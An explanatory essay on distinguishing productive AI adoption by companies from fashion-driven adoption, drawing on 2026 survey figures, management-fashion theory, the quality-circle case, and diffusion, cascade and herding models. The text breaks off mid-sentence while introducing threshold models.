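# Telling useful AI adoption in companies from adoption driven by fashion

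## What an AI adoption figure can and cannot mean

An AI adoption rate is the share of companies, or of workers, that report or show any use of artificial intelligence. Statistical offices, central banks, consultancies and payment companies publish such rates, and economists, investors and governments read them as early signs of how far AI will change the economy. The rates include both firms that expect to produce more with AI and firms that adopt it because of a shared belief that an up-to-date company ought to have it. Business scholars call this a management fashion when the belief turns out to be short-lived.

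*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of the firms used some form of AI, but 89% of the executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. *Half a per cent in three years*, by the consultant Heaton (2026), cites Bank of England figures from November 2026 in which British firms put the gain from AI at about 0.5% over three years.

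The 89% includes firms that do not use AI, so it slightly overstates the share of users that noticed no effect. If every firm that noticed an effect was a user, then 11 out of every 69 users noticed one, or about one in six. The rest use AI but credit it with no change in their sales per employee. The adoption rate would be 69% whether most of these firms are following a fashion, or whether their gains are real but late or too small for an executive to notice.

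### The basic terms

Adoption is the step from not using a technology to using it at all. By the loosest definition, a bakery whose owner asks a chatbot to draft one job advertisement has adopted AI. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. In the US Census Bureau figures behind Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, for example, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. (Yotzov and colleagues found 78% for the United States. The two surveys differ in whom they ask and in what they count as use.)

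Depth of use is how much an adopter uses the technology, including how many tasks it is used for and how many workers use it. The executives in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week, so they count as adopters, but their use is shallow.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. If a workshop of ten joiners goes from 200 chairs a week to 220, its labour productivity rises by 10%, from 20 chairs per joiner to 22. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is what remains of output growth once economists have subtracted the contributions of measured labour and capital:

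TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Here α is capital's share of income, often about a third. Suppose the workshop's owner made the extra chairs by adding 15% more machines, with the same joiners working the same hours. TFP growth is then 10% − (⅓ × 15%) − 0 = 5%, so half of the gain came from having more equipment. This matters for AI because a firm can raise its labour productivity by spending heavily on computers and software. TFP comes closer to measuring whether the firm's output grew faster than its inputs.

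Both measures also move for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. Frey (2026) points out in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that US labour productivity grew at an annualised 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, while a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder grew by only 0.2% over the year. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers a quarter and the second a year, but it is a reason not to credit every good quarter to AI.

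A general purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts its users to invent other things. Electricity is the standard example. Companies outside the power industry built refrigerators and assembly lines around it, but it took decades to transform factories (Peck, 2026, *AI's anti-change agents*). If AI belongs in the same class, we would expect its early effects to be small, but we would expect the same if it were of little use.

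### Why a firm adopted and what adoption did

People who ask whether AI adoption is "real" often combine two separate questions: whether the firm adopted AI because it expected a gain or because of social pressure, and whether it gained anything.

AI adoption is fashion-driven when it is prompted by a shared belief that up-to-date firms use the technology. It is useful when it raises the adopter's output, quality or profit, net of all costs. The first definition concerns motive and the second concerns effect, so a single purchase can be both. Four invented firms illustrate the possible combinations.

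| | Adoption brought a net gain | Adoption brought none |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm had evidence of a likely gain** | Harrow, a freight broker | Castell, an insurer |
| **The firm followed other firms** | Ormond, an accountancy practice | Velmar, a food manufacturer |

Harrow's managers timed the work in their office and found that clerks spent a third of the day retyping customs forms. They tried an AI tool on one desk for six weeks and bought it for the other desks when that one cleared more shipments. Harrow gains more from the tool than it spends on licences and on the time needed to check the forms.

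Castell prepared in the same way. In its trial, staff summarised insurance claims in half the usual time. But each claim then waits for a senior adjuster's signature, and the number of adjusters hasn't changed. Summaries now reach the queue sooner, but customers are paid no faster, and the company pays for the software. The adoption failed, although the managers' decision was reasonable given what they knew.

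A director at Velmar asked at two consecutive board meetings what the company was doing about AI. Velmar then bought 2,000 licences for an AI tool and put a paragraph about AI in its annual report. Most of its staff open the tool about once a month.

Ormond's partners had no better reason to adopt AI than Velmar's board. They bought licences because two rival practices had announced theirs, and they could not have said what the software was for. But their junior staff found that it was good at matching invoices to bank entries, and within a year the practice was closing its clients' monthly books in six days instead of nine. A company's motive for adopting a tool is therefore an unreliable guide to the tool's effect, because a company that buys it to imitate others may still give it to people who find a use for it. This may happen quite often with a technology as cheap to try and as flexible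 as a chatbot.

Most real firms have mixed motives for adopting AI, and some cannot tell whether they are more like Ormond or Velmar. Peck describes a dinner for human resources executives at which one guest had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of the value created. That company could resemble either one, and the guest did not know which.

There is a little evidence that managers' belief in AI does not predict its results. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma reports that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. Optimism differs somewhat from motive, since an optimistic manager may have run a careful trial or only absorbed the general excitement. Still, if expecting a gain reliably led to one, some link ought to appear.

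### A question of proportions and timing

Any large wave of adoption probably contains all four kinds of firm, so "real or fad?" has no yes-or-no answer. What matters for the economy is how many of each there are and how much the useful adopters gain. Let *a* be the adoption rate, *u* the share of adopters whose adoption is useful, *g* the average gain among them and *c* the average net loss among the other adopters. If all firms are the same size, then

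average gain across all firms = *a* × [*u* × *g* − (1 − *u*) × *c*]

Suppose that 70% of firms adopt, that the unsuccessful adopters lose nothing, and that the average gain is 0.3%, which is close to what the executives' answers in the four-country survey imply. Then *u* × *g* must be about 0.43%, which is consistent with two situations that have very different prospects for growth. Every adopter may have gained 0.43%, too little for most of them to notice, in which case there is no group of leaders for the others to catch up with. Or one adopter in ten may have gained 4.3% and the others nothing, in which case a few firms have learnt to use a powerful technology and there is a lot of room for growth if the others can copy them.

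Surveys give only a loose idea of *u*. The four-country survey suggests that at most about one user in six has noticed an effect on productivity. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a more favourable survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly use AI and 37% credited it with some positive effect on earnings. That would be roughly two users in five. McKinsey's respondents lean towards very large companies, and, as Benaich says, such answers do not estimate what earnings would have been without AI.

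Motive isn't in the formula, but it determines how much anyone can learn from *a*. If firms adopt only after finding evidence of a gain, each new adopter is some evidence that the technology produces one, and a forecaster can infer something about *u* and *g* from a rising adoption rate. But if firms adopt because others have, the rate can climb from 20% to 70% without the forecaster learning anything more about *u* and *g*. Motive also affects whether adoption lasts. A firm that bought AI to keep up with its rivals may cancel when AI goes out of fashion, unless, like Ormond, it has found a use for it by then.

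A survey in 2026 that finds few gains from AI is good evidence about 2026 but much weaker evidence about 2030, because the gains can come later. A firm that is retraining its staff and rebuilding its processes around AI can look less productive for a few years before it looks more productive, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Castell could also change its rule on signatures next spring and start to gain from software it already owns.

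The formula also helps in interpreting evidence about what AI can do. A demonstration that a model drafts sound contracts in a minute is evidence about the *g* that a competent user could reach, but not about *u*. A law firm may give that model to people who distrust it and redraft every line. The Bank of England's regional staff, whom Heaton quotes, report gains at firms "using AI proficiently and at sufficient scale", and a firm can buy licences without using AI in that way. Equally, nobody can judge the software from Velmar's idle licences.

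The obvious next step is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) finds a positive and statistically significant relationship between AI adoption and labour productivity in Europe, strongest for image recognition and process automation. But Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms with higher productivity, and those with faster productivity growth in 2025, were more likely to use AI. Some of the relationship may therefore exist because successful firms can afford to experiment.

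### Who needs the answer, and what each mistake costs

Central banks need to know whether AI adoption is useful because productivity growth limits how fast an economy can expand without inflation. On 4 November 2026 the Bank of England's rate-setting committee voted to raise its interest rate to 4%, and the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) cites stronger than expected economic activity as one reason. According to Heaton, the Bank also estimates that new AI activity made up just under a fifth of UK growth since the start of the year, and that this growth appears to come from developing and installing AI, with little sign yet of wider gains among the firms that use it. A committee that mistook a boom among AI sellers for higher productivity among buyers would overestimate the economy's spare capacity and set interest rates too low.

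Treating adoption driven by fashion as productivity overstates AI's near-term impact. British firms credit AI with 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year so far, and expect about 0.9 points a year over the next three years. If a forecaster relies on that expectation and the true pace stays at 0.15 points, the forecast will overestimate the level of productivity by a little over 2% after three years. A finance ministry that budgets on such a forecast will collect less tax than it planned for, and investors who rely on it will overpay. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned that investors may be pricing in gains that arrive late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026).

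The opposite mistake is to treat a slow payoff as a fashion, which understates AI's later impact. If the forecaster assumes that AI adds 0.15 points a year to productivity growth for a decade and the true figure is 0.9, the forecast for productivity ends up about 8 percentage points too low. The gap in growth rates is the same as before but has longer to build up. Using a longer period for this mistake seems fair, because an overestimate of the next three years shows up in the data fairly soon, whereas a government that has written AI off may delay training and regulation that take years to prepare. It may also miss gains within its reach. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* estimates that closing what it calls the "AI ambition gap" could add 0.5 to 0.7 points a year to UK productivity growth.

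People can easily declare a fashion over too early. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census Bureau data in which AI use among the largest American companies seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reran the numbers a year later. The Bureau had since broadened its question, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable, but on the new question alone the share rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October. The rise does not show that those companies gained anything. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, wrote recently that AI had brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology sector, and Peck reports Slok's data showing flat revenue per worker and flat profit margins in those companies. Slok may well be right about the payoff so far, but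 that would not mean that none is coming.

Both mistakes also matter to people who forecast an AI takeoff, a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply because AI contributes to its own development or to the economy that funds it. An AI company earns as much from one of Velmar's licences as from one of Harrow's, so adoption driven by fashion can fund research and data centres for as long as it lasts. However, the AI company is more likely to lose Velmar's revenue than Harrow's.

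## How management fashions rise and fall

An AI company keeps the revenue from a customer like Velmar only as long as the fashion lasts, so it matters how such fashions usually end. Business scholars have studied them for decades, mostly in techniques that have little to do with computers. Eric Abrahamson of Columbia University developed the best-known theory. In *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991), he complained that most research on how innovations spread assumed that they benefit the firms that adopt them. That assumption makes it hard even to ask when useless techniques spread, or when firms reject useful ones. Abrahamson thought that useful and useless adoption could happen at the same time.

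The theory rests on an older idea from sociology that organisations need to look well run as well as be well run.

### The need to look well run

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that many organisations have departments, plans and procedures because outsiders expect them to. The standard view was that these coordinate the work, but researchers who watched organisations from the inside kept finding that people broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. Outsiders such as investors, customers and courts treat a personnel department or a safety programme as the mark of a responsible organisation, and they may withdraw their support from one that lacks it. In one of the paper's examples, a company commissions an economic analysis of its plans. Perhaps nobody reads or believes it, but it reassures investors, and if a plan fails, the managers can show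 that they were careful.

Meyer and Rowan call such expectations "myths" because people accept the practice without checking its results. The practice may still work. They apply the idea to technology too, noting that expensive equipment can bring a hospital or a business prestige even when it adds costs and contributes nothing to production.

A practice adopted for appearances can get in the way of the work. Firms usually solve this by decoupling, which means formally adopting the practice while leaving the actual work unchanged. Velmar has done this with its 2,000 licences and its paragraph in the annual report. Decoupling also discourages measurement, because a careful evaluation would expose the gap between the official practice and the real one. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals that try to ignore their own cure rates. So when a firm cannot say what it gained from a practice,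 its managers may have preferred not to find out, though the gain may also just be hard to measure.

In 1983 two other sociologists, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, described three pressures that make organisations in the same line of business become more alike. Coercive pressure comes from organisations a firm depends on, such as a regulator or a large customer. Mimetic pressure leads managers who do not know what works to copy a firm that seems to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members take the same courses, join the same associations and carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. Ormond, the accountancy practice that bought AI because two rivals had, gave in to mimetic pressure. If its largest client had insisted on AI bookkeeping, the pressure would have been coercive.

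Firms can end up alike because the same practice works for all of them, so their similarity alone does not show that they were conforming. Nearly every company has telephones, for example, and few people would attribute that to social pressure. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this literature, criticises researchers for a related mistake, treating similarity as a cause of the spread of practices when DiMaggio and Powell had meant it as a possible result.

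### How a technique comes into fashion

Meyer and Rowan explain why managers take up accepted techniques, but not why they drop them a few years later. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, explains this by adding a second expectation. People expect managers to be rational, using the most efficient means to important ends, but they also expect managers to make progress, using new and better techniques over time. In much of management, nobody can tell which means is the most efficient, so managers need techniques that other people *believe* are both efficient and new. A technique that every firm has used for ten years may still look efficient, but it no longer looks like progress. People then have to believe that some other technique leads the field, or progress will seem to have stopped.

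This creates a market in which managers buy from consulting firms, management gurus, business media and business schools. Abrahamson calls these sellers fashion setters. They take a technique through four stages.

A management fashion begins with creation, when someone, often a practising manager, invents a technique or rediscovers a forgotten one. In the next stage, selection, fashion setters pick the few techniques they guess managers will want. Abrahamson admits that almost nothing is known about this stage, but compares it to car design. When some buyers in the 1980s took to cars with rounded bodies, designers learnt that an even rounder model would sell the following year. Managers' tastes and the supply of techniques influence each other in the same way.

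In the processing stage, fashion setters have to convince managers that some goal is urgent, that the technique is the best way to reach it, and that it improves on whatever came before. The evidence they offer varies in quality. Job enrichment, a fashion for giving workers more varied and responsible tasks, had solid research behind it, but the case for other techniques rested on little more than the example of a successful company that used them.

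Dissemination, the last stage, happens through magazines, books, courses and the consultants' own journals. Spell (1999) traced five fashions through the literature in *Where do management fashions come from, and how long do they stay?* and found evidence that they appear in the popular press before academic journals. If that pattern is general, research that could test a technique tends to be published after firms have started to buy it.

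Abrahamson offers several reasons why the belief then fades. One is status. Well-regarded firms adopt a technique to stand out, lesser-known firms copy them, and once everyone has it the leaders need something new. Another is disappointment. Managers who hoped for a near-magical remedy become frustrated when it fails, which makes them receptive to the next one. The sellers also have an interest in turnover. *Clashing Fashions and Institutions* (Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues, 2015) describes sellers as continually debunking older techniques to sell newer ones. In that account, management by objectives gave way to job enrichment, then quality circles, total quality management, business process re-engineering and Six Sigma.

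### Quality circles

A quality circle is a group of workers who meet to discuss how to improve the quality of what they make. American companies adopted them at the start of the 1980s, when Japanese competitors were beating them on quality. Supporters argued partly that Japanese companies had used quality circles during Japan's economic boom, so American companies that used them could expect a boom too.

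Abrahamson tracks the fashion for quality circles through publications and surveys. The number of articles on them in a large business database rose steeply in the early 1980s, fell after 1983 and was back at its old level by 1986. The thickness of the International Association of Quality Circles' yearly conference proceedings followed a similar curve. Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982, and one estimate put the figure for the Fortune 500 at 90%. A later survey indicated that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted them in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987.

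Together, the two Fortune 500 figures mean that the share of these companies using quality circles fell from 90% to less than 18% in roughly five years, or from about 450 companies to fewer than 90 in 1987. The numbers are less reliable than they look, since they come from different researchers, and a company that ran a few circles in one factory could presumably count as an adopter. But the fall is so large that most of it would remain even after generous corrections.

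The figures record only whether companies kept their quality circles, not what the circles did for quality while they lasted, so they do not show that the circles failed. Abrahamson points out that a technique can also lose popularity because conditions change again and the problem it helped with shrinks. That seems unlikely here, because the next fashion, total quality management, pursued the same goal on a larger scale, so managers evidently still saw quality as a problem.

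This case shows the risk of forecasting from adoption rates. An analyst who saw a 90% adoption rate in the early 1980s and assumed it would last would have been badly wrong within five years. But the researchers Lawler and Mohrman, who made the 90% estimate in 1985, predicted the decline in the same work.

Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in *Management Fashion*, a later article on the same case, studied both how much people wrote about quality circles and what they wrote. While the fashion was growing, its promoters wrote in emotional and enthusiastic terms and reasoned poorly. During the decline, when most of the money had already been spent, the writing became calm, reasoned and full of qualifications. Abrahamson and Fairchild interpret this as "superstitious" learning, in which people feel strongly that they are learning but are mistaken about what causes what.

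This suggests a simple but limited test for later fashions, which is whether people write about them excitedly or soberly. A shift to sober writing shows that the excitement is over, but it can't by itself show whether firms are giving up a technique or have grown used to it. People probably wrote excitedly about electricity too, and they write soberly about it now because it is ordinary.

### Fashion as a way of learning

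Abrahamson argues that management fashions are partly a response to real problems, though many readers took him to be saying that managers are gullible. Clothes only have to look attractive and up to date, but a management technique also has to address real conditions. Competition, economic downturns and strikes all open gaps between how a firm performs and how its managers want it to perform, and managers look for remedies.

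Some of these gaps keep reopening. A company that centralises its decisions gains control but loses flexibility, so after a few years decentralising looks attractive to its managers. A few years after that, they want the control back. Each time they are responding to a real drawback of the arrangement they have, although from the outside they seem to be following a fashion.

Technical and economic forces compete with social and psychological ones in shaping management fashions. When the technical forces are strong, a fashion can help firms learn collectively by drawing managers' attention to a common problem and getting many firms to try the same remedy at once. In *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, a reply to readers, Abrahamson (1996) described some as indignant at the suggestion that psychology has any influence on which techniques become popular, and others as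 delighted to see consultants exposed. Abrahamson thought both groups had missed the main point, that fashions deserve serious attention because they are more than psychology.

Ormond learnt in this way. Without the fashion, its staff might have taken years longer to find out that AI could match invoices to bank entries. But a firm learns only if somebody there uses the technique seriously and notices the result, and decoupling prevents both. If most adopters behave like Velmar, thousands of firms can try a technique and learn almost nothing about it.

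### Objections to the theory

Much of the evidence for management fashions comes from counting articles, but what people publish about a technique can differ from what firms do with it. Aksom (2022), in *Reconciling conflicting predictions about transience and persistence of management concepts*, argues that when a popular technique drops out of the news, firms have often come to take it for granted rather than abandoned it, and the media have moved on to something newer. E-mail is an obvious case, since few business magazines now run articles on why companies should adopt it. The surveys confirm that use of quality circles fell along with the coverage, but this has to be checked for each technique. Aksom also notes that most new techniques never become popular, so the well-known fashions are an unusual group.

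Fashions are also hard to identify because they are by definition transitory, which nobody can observe until they are over. More than a century ago, some employers introduced company churches and some introduced paid holidays. Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues note that the churches vanished, while paid holidays became so normal that people no longer think of them as a technique. People at the time would have had trouble telling which would last. Even hindsight does not always show whether a technique was a fashion. *Fad, fashion and fit* (2001) used the published literature to try to place three techniques on a path from passing fad to lasting fit. It put quality circles on the border between fad and fashion and re-engineering in the fad phase, but could not place statistical process control, a method of monitoring production with statistics.

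Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues try to get around this by studying 579 techniques together and calculating a hazard rate, the risk that a technique disappears at a given age:

hazard rate at age *t* = techniques that disappear at age *t* ÷ techniques that survived to age *t*

If 100 techniques reach their fifth year and 12 disappear during it, the hazard rate at age five is 12%. The rate should rise with age if fashion is the stronger force, because sellers gain more from replacing a technique as it gets older. It should fall with age if habit and acceptance are stronger, because people come to take the technique for granted. This approach is sensible because it replaces the question of whether one technique is a fashion with the question of how likely techniques are to disappear at a given age. However, the odds come from techniques such as re-engineering, and it is unclear how far they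 apply to a technology.

A practice may also survive under a new name after its old label disappears. Abrahamson treats quality circles as a forerunner of the total quality movement. If a company closed its circles in 1986 and started a total quality programme in 1988, the surveys would show it abandoning one fashion and adopting another. But the company may have been improving the same idea throughout, or it may have paid twice for the same idea under different names.

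Perhaps the theory's most serious weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome. It can attribute a technique's popularity to social forces if the technique turns out to be useless, or to technical forces if it turns out to be useful. The theory describes well how beliefs about techniques spread and get replaced, but finding out whether a given technique works requires examining the technique itself.

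### Where AI fits and where it does not

Information technology has also had fashions, in which researchers and practitioners take up a topic in a burst and then lose interest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* describes research that examined 109 large American companies' spending on eight fashionable technologies between 1994 and 2003 and found real consequences for the companies. Some of the technologies were evidently useful as well as fashionable. The eight included business process re-engineering, but also e-commerce, data warehouses and software for managing customer relationships, all of which are still in wide use. Another, the "application service provider", has nearly vanished as a label, but what it referred to, software that firms rent over the internet, has become standard.

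The fashion setters that Abrahamson lists are all active in AI. Consultancies advise companies on how to adopt it, and some of them also publish adoption rates. A manager whose firm does not use AI learns from a survey like McKinsey's that the firm is behind. An adoption figure can therefore raise adoption, whatever it measures. (Consultants' advice has its critics. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, cites the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who regard it as dubious at best.)

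Some fashion setters also did not exist in 1996. Abrahamson and Piazza (2020), in *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature for the Digital Age*, argue that social media have radically changed how managers discover new practices and how those practices spread. Managers can now also ask a chatbot what to do. Rogelberg reports that researchers have coined the word "trendslop" for what AI produces when people ask it to resolve problems at work. If managers take such advice, AI is both a product of the fashion market and a supplier to it.

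Abrahamson's theory also requires that managers cannot easily tell what works. This was true of generative AI in its first years. *What We Do Not Know* (2025), a systematic review, found only 42 relevant peer-reviewed studies of the use of GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, in business management in the 22 months after its release. That was too few for consultants or journalists to make well-founded statements about how businesses were using it. There is more evidence now, but much of it is executives' own estimates. There is also evidence of pressure to look progressive. Copenhagen Business School's *Has leadership fallen for the entrepreneurial hype* describes businesses rushing to test generative AI, partly to prove that they are entrepreneurial. Its example is Denmark, where 28% of companies reported using AI in 2024, the highest rate in the European Union.

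The evidence on decoupling is thinner. *AI in Action*, a conference paper based on seven case studies, starts from the observation that many organisations struggle to move from symbolic adoption to meaningful use. It classes the results of adoption as transformative, operational or illusory. This supports the idea that adoption under pressure from hype can lead to real use as well as pretence, but seven cases can't show how often each happens.

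Other features of AI adoption fit the pattern of a fashion less well. In a fashion, enthusiasm should come early and sober doubt late. University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026) reports on a study of 200,000 posts on X from the first five months after ChatGPT's launch, in which some posts dismissed the tool as nonsense while others called it revolutionary. The researchers, Anna Brattstrom and Hassan Hamadi, call this unusual and see it as mass learning in real time. People who post on X are not a sample of managers, so the study is only loose evidence about companies. AI has also kept spreading for longer than a short fashion would. Articles on quality circles peaked within about three years of the start of the boom, whereas the US Census Bureau's figures show business use of AI still rising in October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT appeared. Some fashions last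 longer than others, so AI may still be one, but the continued rise should lower confidence that it will decline as quality circles did.

The largest difference between AI and past management fashions is that AI keeps improving. A quality circle is a kind of meeting, and it changed little between 1981 and 1987. A company that had tried one for two years knew roughly what it could do and could make an informed decision to abandon it. A company that tried an AI tool in 2023 and gave up has learnt little about the tools on sale in 2026. The bad experiences of other firms it might have learnt from go out of date too.

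A fashion can also survive bad news when the product keeps improving. A supplier can answer any complaint by promising that the next model will fix the problem. This is sometimes true, so customers have a reason to keep paying while they wait. Copenhagen Business School similarly says that hype "buys time while real results catch up". An adviser who sold quality circles had no next model to promise, and had to switch to selling something else.

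Abrahamson's theory is about managers who choose techniques for their organisations. A manager usually has to set up a quality circle, but a clerk can start using a chatbot without asking anyone. Some AI use in companies therefore began with people who had a task to finish and no stakeholders to impress, and the theory does little to explain their choices.

The end of an AI fashion would therefore look different from the end of earlier management fashions. Companies looking for something new replaced quality circles with total quality management, but the same demand can be met within AI as suppliers move from chatbots to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. A company that bought a new AI product every year, got nothing from any of them and cancelled each one for the next would count as an adopter the whole time.

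## Why useful and useless innovations can spread along the same curve

The adoption rate of a successful new product usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Economists, sociologists and marketing researchers have built several models to explain this shape. Some of them assume an innovation must be useful to spread, while others allow a worthless one to spread too, and the curves they produce often look the same. An S-shaped rise in AI use therefore does not by itself show that firms are finding out from one another that AI works.

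### The Bass model

Marketing researchers commonly forecast the sales of new products with a model from Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*. Bass assumed that the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. Let *F* be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. Then

chance that a remaining non-adopter adopts now = *p* + *q* × *F*

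new adoptions now = (*p* + *q* × *F*) × (1 − *F*)

The coefficient of innovation, *p*, measures influences from outside the group, such as advertising, and the coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures the influence of earlier adopters. The teaching notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give average published values of 0.0007 to 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 to 0.53 for *q*.

In a group of 1,000 firms with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.4, firms at first adopt at a rate of 10 a year. Once 500 have adopted, each remaining firm has a 21% yearly chance of adopting, so the rate is 105 a year. Once 900 have adopted, the chance is 37%, but only 100 firms are left, so the rate falls to 37 a year.

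*q* measures only how strongly adoption responds to the number of earlier adopters, so a large *q* doesn't necessarily indicate fashion, despite the word "imitation". Ormond's partners, who bought AI because two rivals had, would raise *q*. So would a freight broker who visited Harrow, watched its clerks clear more shipments and bought the same tool. The equation has no term that separates copying a decision from learning from a result, and no term for firms that give up the product.

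The model predicted the peak in sales for the eleven consumer durables on which Bass tested it, and *Diffusion of New Products* describes the same pattern across many products and countries. Because the curve fits so many different products, it gives forecasters little evidence of why people bought any one of them, which limits its use in telling useful adoption from fashion.

A large *q* can even appear when no firm influences any other. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, show that the typical adoption pattern is consistent either with people learning from each other or with differences between them. Suppose that each firm has a break-even point, the quality at which AI would pay for itself there, and buys on the day the product reaches it. Most firms' break-even points lie near the middle of the range and a few lie far out on either side. If quality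 rises steadily, adoption is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end. If the break-even points follow a bell-shaped pattern called the logistic distribution, the curve is

*F* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*q*(*t* − *m*)))

where *t* is the date and *m* is the date at which half the firms have adopted. The rate of new adoptions along this curve is *q* × *F* × (1 − *F*), which is exactly the Bass model with *p* = 0. A statistician who fitted the Bass model to these firms would report that imitation explained everything, although none of them had looked at what the others were doing.

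### Information cascades

Firms that copy each other for sensible reasons can still all end up making the wrong choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explain how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their simplest model, put here in terms of firms, an innovation is equally likely to be useful or useless. Firms decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each has some private evidence, such as the result of a trial, and sees what earlier firms decided, but not their evidence or how their decisions turned out. A firm adopts if it judges the innovation more likely to be useful than useless, and tosses a coin if it judges the odds to be even.

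Suppose that a trial gives the right answer 60% of the time and that the innovation is in fact useless. The first firm has only its own trial to go on, so it adopts with a probability of 0.4. If it does, the second firm can work out that the first had a favourable trial. The second firm adopts if its own trial is favourable too (0.4). If its trial is unfavourable (0.6), the two results cancel out, and it adopts on the toss of a coin. That gives three possible outcomes for the first two firms:

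- Both adopt: 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28
- Both reject: 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48
- They split: 1 − 0.28 − 0.48 = 0.24

If the first two firms both adopt, the third adopts as well, even if its own trial goes badly. The probability of two adoptions in a row is 0.48 when the innovation is useful and 0.28 when it is useless. The probability of a bad trial is 0.4 when it is useful and 0.6 when it is useless. Multiplying these gives odds of 0.48 × 0.4 to 0.28 × 0.6, or about 53% to 47% in favour of useful. The fourth firm knows that the third would have adopted whatever its trial showed, so it learns nothing from that decision and faces the same odds. It adopts too, and so does every firm after it. This is an information cascade, in which each decision-maker rationally ignores private evidence and copies earlier ones.

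If the first two firms split, their decisions cancel out and the third firm starts afresh. The chance that ten firms decide without starting a cascade is 0.24 to the fifth power, which is less than 0.1%. The probability that a cascade eventually forms on the wrong choice is therefore

0.28 + 0.24 × 0.28 + 0.24² × 0.28 + … = 0.28 / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.37

The same sum gives a 37% chance that firms reject an innovation that is useful.

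A forecaster who sees a thousand firms in a row adopt can therefore be only 63% confident that the innovation is useful, compared with 60% after a single trial. If 101 firms had instead published their trial results and everyone had followed the majority, they would have been right about 98% of the time. Once the cascade began, firms' decisions no longer revealed what their own trials had shown.

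A cascade rests on so little information that a little more can break it. Suppose someone publishes an unfavourable study while firms are adopting in a cascade. By the same arithmetic, even if the study's source is right only 54% of the time, which is less reliable than any firm's own trial, the next firm will go back to relying on its trial, however many firms have already adopted. Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated the effect of occasional evidence like this. With trials that are right 75% of the time, the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth decision is 81% with no public evidence, and 98% if ten pieces of it arrive on average along the way.

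One possible real case of a cascade comes from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share planting it rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers decided it tasted worse. This resembles a cascade breaking, but the growers may simply have tried the corn and disliked it, which would produce the same figures without anyone having ignored their own evidence.

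The model also leaves out much of what firms can find out, since customers, suppliers and former employees talk about results. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a more recent work by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, notes that learning by watching others can combine information efficiently as well as block it. The simple model also allows only a yes-or-no choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the right one, because small differences in what they do reveal what they know. If firms could see how deeply others used AI, they could learn more from one another than from a published adoption rate.

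### Managers who protect their reputations

Firms in a cascade are trying to make money, but a manager who decides for the firm may care more about looking competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that such managers sometimes copy others' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This is rational for their careers, though wasteful for everyone else. In their model, able managers tend to receive the same information, while poor ones receive noise. Employers therefore see disagreement between two managers as a sign that they may be poor ones, so the second manager does better to agree with the first.

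Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, found that managers herd even without this link between able managers' information, except in a special case. An example with invented numbers shows why. An AI project has a 55% chance of success, and would earn £1 million if it succeeded and lose £1.5 million if it failed. Each manager has private information that is right 60% of the time. The first manager receives good news, which raises the chance of success to 65%, and invests. The second receives bad news, which cancels out the good news and returns the chance of success to 55%. The project would then lose £125,000 on average, so the owners would want the second manager to decline. But the project is still more likely to succeed than fail, and success would make a refusal look like poor judgement, so a manager who cares only about reputation invests.

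Every later manager faces the same choice and decides the same way. Their adoption curve would look just like that of managers who had each found a profitable project.

### Bandwagons and success stories

In the threshold model that Abrahamson and Lori Rosenkopf published in 1993, firms differ in how much persuasion they need. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, restate it as

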